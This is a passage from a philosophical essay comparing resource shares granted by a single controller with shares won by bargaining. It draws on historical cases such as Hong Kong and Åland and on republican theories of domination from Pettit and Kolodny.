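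Hong Kong's people had no army, but Beijing had reasons to be careful with them. In 1997 their economy was nearly a fifth the size of mainland China's, though by 2020 it was less than 3 percent. In 2003 about half a million of them marched against a proposed security law, and the local government withdrew it. In 2019 much larger crowds protested against a bill allowing extradition to the mainland. The government dropped that bill too, but the protests went on and some became violent. That November, pro-democracy candidates won more than four-fifths of the seats in local elections.

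On 30 June 2020, the standing committee of China's national legislature imposed a security law on Hong Kong, bypassing the city's legislature. The law punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, with sentences of up to life imprisonment. The chief executive, whom Beijing appoints, chooses which judges may hear such cases, and mainland courts can take over some of them. The standing committee decides what the law means. In 2021 Beijing cut the directly elected seats in the city's legislature from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90 and created a committee to vet every candidate. The city's legislature passed a second security law in 2024. That year, a court sentenced 45 pro-democracy figures to between four and ten years in prison over an unofficial primary election.

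Chinese officials say the law ended months of violence and calls for independence, and that national security is the central government's responsibility in any country. They also say Hong Kong had failed for 23 years to pass the security law that its constitution, the Basic Law, requires. In their view, the autonomy China promised is intact. President Xi Jinping said in 2022 that there was no reason to change such a good system and that it should last a long time.

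Critics answer that the Basic Law requires Hong Kong to pass such a law "on its own", so Beijing took over a task it had left to Hong Kong. They argue that the vaguely defined crimes in Beijing's law have silenced newspapers, parties and unions that had not used violence. The British government declared in 2021 that China was in continuing breach of the Joint Declaration. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had already called the declaration a historical document with no practical significance.

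Beijing is right that the Basic Law required security legislation, but this can't justify the new election rules, which reach far beyond the people who had been violent. The rules also removed most of the peaceful means residents had to resist further changes. Hong Kong has kept its currency, low taxes, separate customs system and common-law courts for business disputes, all of which are also useful to Beijing.

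Britain couldn't enforce the agreement, so it offered many Hong Kong residents a way to move to Britain, and more than 150,000 have done so. The United States imposed sanctions on officials, but neither country got the law repealed. An outside power that can't protect people's share may still be able to take them in, but under a single controller there would be no outside power to do that.

### Åland

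Åland is a group of islands between Sweden and Finland with about 30,000 inhabitants, most of whom speak Swedish. When Finland became independent from Russia in 1917, nearly all the islanders wanted to join Sweden. Finland offered them autonomy in 1920, but their leaders refused, and the Finnish authorities arrested two of those leaders. Britain then took the dispute to the League of Nations.

A League of Nations commission advised that Finland should keep the Åland Islands, but only with stronger guarantees for the islanders. If Finland refused, the commission would recommend letting the islanders vote on whether to leave. The League's council ruled in Finland's favor in June 1921. Finland promised schools that taught in Swedish, a right for locals to buy back land sold to outsiders, and a five-year wait before newcomers could vote in island elections. The League agreed to monitor whether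 Finland kept these promises. That October, ten states signed a convention that made the islands neutral and banned fortifications there.

These terms were partly a bargain, since Finland needed the League to recognise its claim. Finland has since widened Åland's self-government, replacing the original autonomy act in 1951 and again in 1991. When Finland joined the European Union in 1995, Åland held its own referendum and kept its restrictions on who can buy land.

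The islanders' strength can't explain this, because they have no armed forces and make up only about half a percent of Finland's population. The League can't explain most of it either, since it dissolved in 1946. Finland's need for good relations with Sweden may explain more. Finland shares a long border with Russia and has wanted good relations with Sweden since independence, so mistreating Swedish speakers next door to Sweden would have been foolish.

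The law also protects the islands. Finland can change the autonomy act only by the procedure it uses to amend its constitution and with the consent of two-thirds of Åland's parliament. The Medicine Lodge Treaty had a similar rule, but Finnish politicians and courts have respected theirs, and why they have done so needs a separate explanation.

A simpler reason is that Finland would gain very little from breaking its promise. Closing the islands' Swedish schools would benefit hardly anyone. Swedish is a national language throughout Finland, and the party that represents its speakers has sat in most Finnish governments. The islands would be most valuable as a military base, and the ban on stationing soldiers there is the part of the settlement that has been under most pressure. Finland sent troops to the islands during the Second World War, and some Finns have called for an end to the ban since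 the country joined NATO in 2023.

### The five grants compared

The table lists France twice, because the Protestants lost their towns and their right to worship at different times and for different reasons.

| Grant | Recipients' independent power | Outside guarantor | Grantor's gain from seizure | Change of ruler | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French Protestants' towns, 1598 | Considerable, but divided by 1621 | None in the treaty; England tried to help | Large: an end to armed rivals | Henry IV to Louis XIII | Lost by 1629 |
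| French Protestants' worship, 1598 | Very little after 1629 | None; an alliance failed to restore it | Religious unity and prestige | Louis XIII to Louis XIV | Lost in 1685, restored in 1789 |
| Native American treaty land | Strong at first, slight by 1887 | None | Very large: land for settlers | Many | About 65 percent lost between 1887 and 1934 |
| Indian princes' payments, 1950 | Hardly any | None | Small in money, larger in popularity | Nehru, then Shastri, then Indira Gandhi | Abolished in 1971 |
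| Hong Kong's autonomy, 1984 | Economic weight and protest, both weaker by 2020 | Britain, without means of enforcement | Political control | Deng, then Jiang, Hu and Xi | Political freedoms much reduced; economic system mostly kept |
| Åland's autonomy, 1921 | Almost none | The League until 1946; Sweden informally | Small, apart from military use | Many | Kept and extended |

These five cases can't show how often grants survive, because they weren't picked at random. Many famous promises are famous because somebody broke them, and Åland was included because its grant lasted. Even in a random sample, one clear survivor out of five would be compatible with a true survival rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 70 percent.

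The cases show that several protections can fail. Garrisons failed in France, and a rule requiring their consent didn't protect the Kiowa. The low cost of the Indian princes' privileges didn't protect them, and a treaty with a foreign state didn't preserve Hong Kong's elections. Grants can survive changes of ruler, as Åland's autonomy has survived dozens of Finnish governments, but democracy doesn't guarantee that they will last. India and the United States both held elections, but Indian voters had little sympathy for the princes, and many Native Americans weren't citizens until 1924.

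Åland had a friendly neighbour, a consent rule that courts respected, and very little that Finland wanted to take. We can't tell from one case which of these mattered most, or whether Åland needed all of them. We also can't tell from these cases what happens when recipients stay strong and united, because none of these groups did.

In the four cases where recipients lost what they had been granted, the grantor had made its promise to get something, such as peace, land, the princes' states or an orderly handover. It revoked or reduced the grant when the recipients could no longer withhold much that it needed. That fits the theory that promises need power behind them, but such patterns are easy to find in hindsight, and the Indian case fits at least as well with a change in what voters thought was fair.

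A single controller would have no neighboring power, as Finland has Sweden, and nobody could make it respect a consent rule like Åland's. It would still have little to gain from seizing small shares, so Ana would be safer in this respect with one star system than with a billion galaxies.

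## Is pluralism received as a gift worth less than pluralism won by bargaining?

Suppose two worlds contain the same people with the same shares, living the same lives. In both, Ana keeps her galaxies for as long as she lives and nobody bothers her. In the first world, a controller granted the shares and could take them back at any time, but never does. In the second, the parties agreed on the division, and each could have refused it and can still defend its share. Many people would call the second world better, but it is hard to say why, since everyone's life goes the same way in both.

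The worlds differ in how people got their shares and in whether anyone can now take them away, and the first does not determine the second. If a controller gives away galaxies and loses the ability to take them back, the recipients no longer depend on it. The Kiowa bargained for their reservation, but a generation later they held it only as long as Congress allowed.

### The kind master

The best-known argument for the second world comes from *republicanism*, a tradition going back to ancient Rome which holds that free people don't live under anybody else's will. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, uses the Roman example of a slave with a kindly master. The master never interferes, but the slave does what he likes only because the master lets him. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors, and Pettit adds that there must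 be no doorkeeper who could close one.

Pettit calls this kind of power *domination*. One agent dominates another if it can interfere more or less at will in the other's choices, by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or lying about it. The controller in the first world can do all of this to Ana, so it dominates her even though all her doors are open. Berlin thought a prisoner couldn't free himself by learning to like prison. Pettit argued that he couldn't free himself by charming the guard either, since he would still need the guard's permission to leave.

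Pettit objects to some such powers more than others. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) treats domination as clearly objectionable when it threatens someone's basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others and choosing where to live. On this account, people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Owning a billion galaxies is hardly a basic liberty, so a controller might do fairly well on this test if it could reclaim distant galaxies but couldn't touch anyone's home or speech, although a controller whose machines can seize a galaxy can probably seize a house too.

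The bargained world might not be free of domination either. If three parties are equally strong, any two can overpower the third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) discusses this as the "coalition problem". If the possibility of others ganging up counts as domination, everyone is always dominated, so domination is no special objection to a controller. Republican theorists reply that a group has power over someone only if its members are organised or can count on one another to join in. On this view, students who could together chase their professor out of the room don't have power over the professor, because none of them expects the others to follow. Rich diners who want a homeless man removed from a restaurant do have power over him, because they can expect the staff and the other diners to help.

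Parties who jointly guarantee one another's shares raise a similar question. The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that a people strong enough to restrain a state could harm any individual just by ceasing to restrain it. Pettit answers that people can share a plan for one thing without sharing a plan for the opposite. Drivers who follow the rules of the road can avoid collisions together, but they have no shared plan for attacking cyclists. This answer is less convincing for a few great powers, who can meet and make new plans. Ana would be safe from domination in the bargained world only while no alliance was ready to take her galaxies.

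Kolodny thinks republicans have misidentified what troubles people about kind masters. In *The Pecking Order* (2024), a summary of his book of the same name, he argues that people have a distinctive objection to being set beneath someone else in a social hierarchy. According to Wilson's (2024) review of the book, also titled *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny isolates this objection by imagining a state that gives everyone all the help they could claim and uses force only where it is justified. Something about such a state still seems to need justifying, and Kolodny thinks it is the fact that some people stand above the rest.

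The first world is similar, since Ana can complain only about the controller's position. Kolodny thinks inequalities of power are less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, if they are brief, narrow or easy to escape, or if the people involved are equals in some other relationship. A controller with lasting power over everyone meets none of these conditions. It could still weaken the objection by using no more discretion than its task required and by giving everyone an equal opportunity to influence its decisions.

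The two accounts differ most over a controller that doesn't want its power. As Pettit reads Kolodny, a power imbalance makes the weaker party inferior only if the stronger party uses or welcomes its power, or if the weaker party submits to it, for instance by feeling grateful that the other doesn't use it. Pettit's example is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband has power over her by law and custom. If he had only goodwill towards her and regretted his power, she would no longer be his inferior in Kolodny's sense, but he would still dominate her.

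The accounts also differ on cases where an AI system can revoke shares. Kolodny thinks only human individuals can rank above one another, so Ana would be inferior only to whoever could instruct the AI. Pettit accepts that organisations can dominate people, and the same reasoning seems to apply to an AI that decides for itself what to permit.

Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, calls the concern with domination an "unstable amalgam" of two other concerns, protection from interference and freedom from hierarchy. If he is right, it is better to ask separately how safe Ana's galaxies are and whether anyone stands above her. But it may not be obvious why standing below someone is bad if Ana never loses anything by it. *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* (2024), a review of Kolodny's book, questions whether he has adequately explained this.

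### If the lives are equally good

*Welfarists* think the value of a world depends only on how well people's lives go. The lives in the two worlds are the same, so on this view the worlds are equally good. If the second seems better, that may be because we imagine people in the first feeling anxious or humiliated, which the comparison rules out.

This reply works well if a good life consists of good experiences. It works less well if a good life consists of getting what one wants, because Ana may want to live without needing anyone's permission. She gets that only in the second world, so on this view the lives can be equally good only if nobody in the first world minds depending on the controller.

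Such wishes matter because the gains from moral trade are measured by each party's own values. Suppose Ben values galaxies linearly and would give up a fifth of them to hold the rest independently. Then 100 granted galaxies are worth as much to him as 80 independent ones, and the controller would have to grant him 125 to match the 100 he could have got by bargaining. Someone who didn't mind dependence would need no extra galaxies.

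Another reply is that the controller's power is bad only because the controller might use it. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the controller will revoke Ana's share, and a 2 percent chance that a war will destroy it in the bargained world. Someone who cared only about risk would prefer the controller. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, asks whether republicans and their liberal critics have identified two different things or one. They might have identified two things that usually occur together.

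Pettit agrees that the probability of interference matters, but thinks that being under someone's power is a separate reason for concern, however unlikely they are to use it. Even if the controller were no more likely than an asteroid to destroy Ana's home, she would still be living there only with the controller's permission.

The asteroid example shows that power differs from danger, but not how much the difference matters. Our intuitions about kind masters come from a world where masters died, went bankrupt and sold their slaves, so we struggle to imagine a master who poses no risk. If the controller posed none, the remaining objection would probably be too weak to justify a war, or a division that left many people with nothing.

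Goldwater argues that the standard cases of supposed unfreedom without interference actually involve interference. This seems plausible for the first world. To keep its power to revoke shares, the controller would presumably have to stop Ana from building defences that could defeat it. She would then lack an option she has in the second world, even if she never wanted to use it.

### People with nothing to bargain with

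The comparison assumes that people get the same shares in both worlds, which leaves out the best argument for the gift. What people get by bargaining depends on what they can withhold or destroy, so a controller could give a share to people who can do neither and might otherwise get nothing.

In 1955 the philosopher Richard Braithwaite imagined two neighbours, a pianist and a trumpeter, who can play only during the same hour each evening. The trumpeter would rather both of them played than neither, while the pianist prefers silence to both playing. The trumpeter therefore has less to fear if they don't agree, and Braithwaite gave him about three-fifths of the evenings. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. Being able to put up with noise doesn't give the trumpeter a better claim to play. Rawls wanted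 people to choose principles of justice as if they didn't know their own position, so that nobody could exploit an advantage.

Brian Barry extended this criticism to bargaining theories of justice in *Theories of Justice* (1989). These theories start from what each party would get without an agreement, so inequalities at the starting point carry over into the result. The theories may correctly describe what rational people would accept, but rational people can accept very unfair terms when the alternative is worse.

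David Gauthier defended bargaining in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), but argued that nobody may bargain from a position they reached by making others worse off than if they had never met. In his example, masters offer to free their slaves if the slaves will go on serving them voluntarily. Both sides would gain, and the masters would no longer have to pay for whips and guards. But once free, the slaves would have no reason to keep serving, because only the earlier coercion had made the deal attractive. Gauthier thought that people have good reason to keep agreements that start fairly and benefit everyone. He accepted that animals, and people unable to contribute anything, fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

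Suppose Ana and Ben can build spaceships but Carl can't. Without harming anyone, Ana and Ben could each settle 40 of 100 galaxies, but they would have to cooperate to reach the last 20. If they fought, Ana would end up with 10 galaxies and Ben with 40, and the war would ruin the rest. The table assumes that Ana and Ben split the gain from any agreement equally.

| How they divide the galaxies | Ana | Ben | Carl |
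|---|---|---|---|
| A bargain to avoid war | 35 | 65 | 0 |
| A bargain without threats, as Gauthier wants | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| An equal grant | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| A grant by a controller who dislikes Ana | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Gauthier's restriction takes away the advantage Ben gets from war but does nothing for Carl. Many beings are in Carl's position, including animals, young children, future people and any digital minds that can't resist their owners. A controller could provide for all of them even if they had nothing to offer, but it could just as easily leave out anyone it disliked, as the last row shows.

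Carl might also get something in a bargained world if Ana or Ben cared enough to bargain on his behalf. A large group of powerholders is more likely to include someone sympathetic to him than a lone controller is to be sympathetic. But a sympathetic controller could give Carl an equal share, whereas one sympathetic bargainer among 100 could probably win him only a small one. People like Carl may therefore be more likely to get something through bargaining, but more likely to get an equal share as a gift.

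### What dependence does to recipients

People who depend on a controller probably wouldn't live as they would in a bargained world. Suppose Ana values her whole share at 10,000. Using one galaxy for a religion the controller dislikes would be worth 100 to her, and the next best use would be worth 90. If she thinks the religion would raise her risk of losing everything by more than 0.1 percentage points, she does better to give it up, because the expected loss is greater than the 10 she would gain. The controller needn't threaten her or even know about her plans. A more generous grant makes the problem worse, because a smaller risk is enough to deter her when she has more to lose.

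If everyone reasons like this, the controller will never revoke a share and will look perfectly tolerant. So someone who thinks that only the risk of interference matters should ask what the risk would be if Ana founded her religion, not how often the controller interferes. Carter and Matthew Kramer, another critic of republicanism, can explain her loss in these terms. She can practise the religion or keep her share, but she may not be able to do both.

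People under a powerful ruler also do things to show loyalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Václav Havel's example of a grocer in communist Czechoslovakia who displays the regime's slogans in his shop window. He shows that he is cooperating, and he extends the regime's influence by putting pressure on other shopkeepers to do the same. The economist Timur Kuran argues that when people hide their real views, each underestimates how many others agree. Recipients of galaxies might similarly praise the controller in public while thousands of them privately share the same objection.

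There is some evidence that people become more cautious without being threatened. Jon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles about terrorism fell after news reports in June 2013 revealed how much internet traffic the US government was monitoring. Reading those articles was legal, and few readers can have expected punishment. (Other changes in the news may explain part of the fall.)

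Such caution would reduce the gains from trade as well as people's freedom. In the earlier market where nine people shared Ana's values and one shared Ben's, the tenth person gained 850 from trade and the others about 6 each. Suppose the controller sees a taste for far galaxies as a sign of disloyalty, so the tenth person hides it and doesn't trade. Everyone then loses those gains, and most of the loss falls on the person with unusual values.

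Silence would also mislead a controller trying to work out the result of trade by itself. If its AI systems learned what people wanted by watching their choices, they would wrongly conclude that nobody wanted the things everyone was afraid to request. People might not even develop values that they expected the controller to dislike. Forethought's worry that people without power won't champion rare values would then apply even to recipients who owned whole galaxies. The controller would be less likely to hear arguments for those values than if it faced equals, even if it didn't surround itself with yes-men.

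A controller that wanted honest recipients could publish a short list of reasons for revoking a share, let people trade anonymously, and have independent judges hear disputes. Pettit suggests that people who lose from a state's decision should have good reason to think that it was just tough luck and didn't depend on anyone's hostility, and the same test applies here. Ana might accept a tax on her galaxies under a rule that applied to everybody. But if the controller could suspend the rule whenever it liked, she would still have to wonder whether it had chosen the rule because of her religion.

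Bargaining partners can also dislike Ana's religion, and she might hide it to get a better deal from them. She has less reason to hide it if she has many possible partners, because if one refuses to deal with her, she can go to another, and the one who refused can't take what she already has. If one partner controlled everything she needed, her position would be much closer to a recipient's.

### If someone seized the power unlawfully

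Suppose the controller took power in a coup before it divided the galaxies. It would have taken away everyone's say in what should happen to the distant galaxies, even though nobody owned them. By handing out shares, it would return part of what it took, and people would have no more reason to be grateful than if a thief had returned part of their money. A controller that people had lawfully chosen and that made the same grant would still dominate them by Pettit's standard, but it wouldn't have wronged them in this way.

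For a welfarist, the coup matters only through its effects, including the example it sets. If people promised to forgive any coup that led to a generous division, more people would attempt one, and the winner might not be generous. So people have good reason not to make that promise, even if withholding forgiveness would do no good once a controller was securely in power.

A bargained division can also rest on past crimes, because many of the states that would bargain took their territory by force. David Hume observed in 1748 that almost every government he knew of had begun in usurpation or conquest. If an unlawful origin could never be put right, hardly any government would be legitimate today.

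Later consent is the obvious remedy, and it has sometimes worked. Pettit cites the US Constitution as a change made outside the existing constitutional rules. The Articles of Confederation required every state legislature to agree to amendments, but the Constitution of 1787 was to take effect once conventions in nine of the 13 states approved it. Few people now consider the Constitution invalid for that reason. The states had a real choice, and Rhode Island stayed out until 1790. But enslaved people had no say, and hardly any women could vote.

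A vote proves little if people are afraid to refuse. General Pinochet took power in Chile in a coup in 1973. In 1980, according to the official count, 67 percent of voters approved a constitution that kept him in office. There was no electoral register, the country was under a state of emergency, and his opponents could barely campaign. In the 1988 plebiscite, voters were registered, and the opposition had time on television and could check the count. 56 percent voted against him. Some people had surely changed their minds in eight years, but the 1980 result is still poor evidence of consent.

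Hume doubted that people consent to a government just by staying in the country. He compared them to a man carried onto a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. A person who accepts a galaxy from a controller who holds all the others is in much the same position. To consent freely, the recipients would need advisers the controller couldn't influence and a real chance to refuse, and the controller would have to give up power if they refused. If the recipients could enforce these conditions, the controller would no longer be in sole control, and any division they approved would be a bargain.

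Even a free vote might not settle everything. A large majority could forgive the controller for what it had done to them, but not on behalf of people it had killed or imprisoned. People born later could also ask for a vote of their own.
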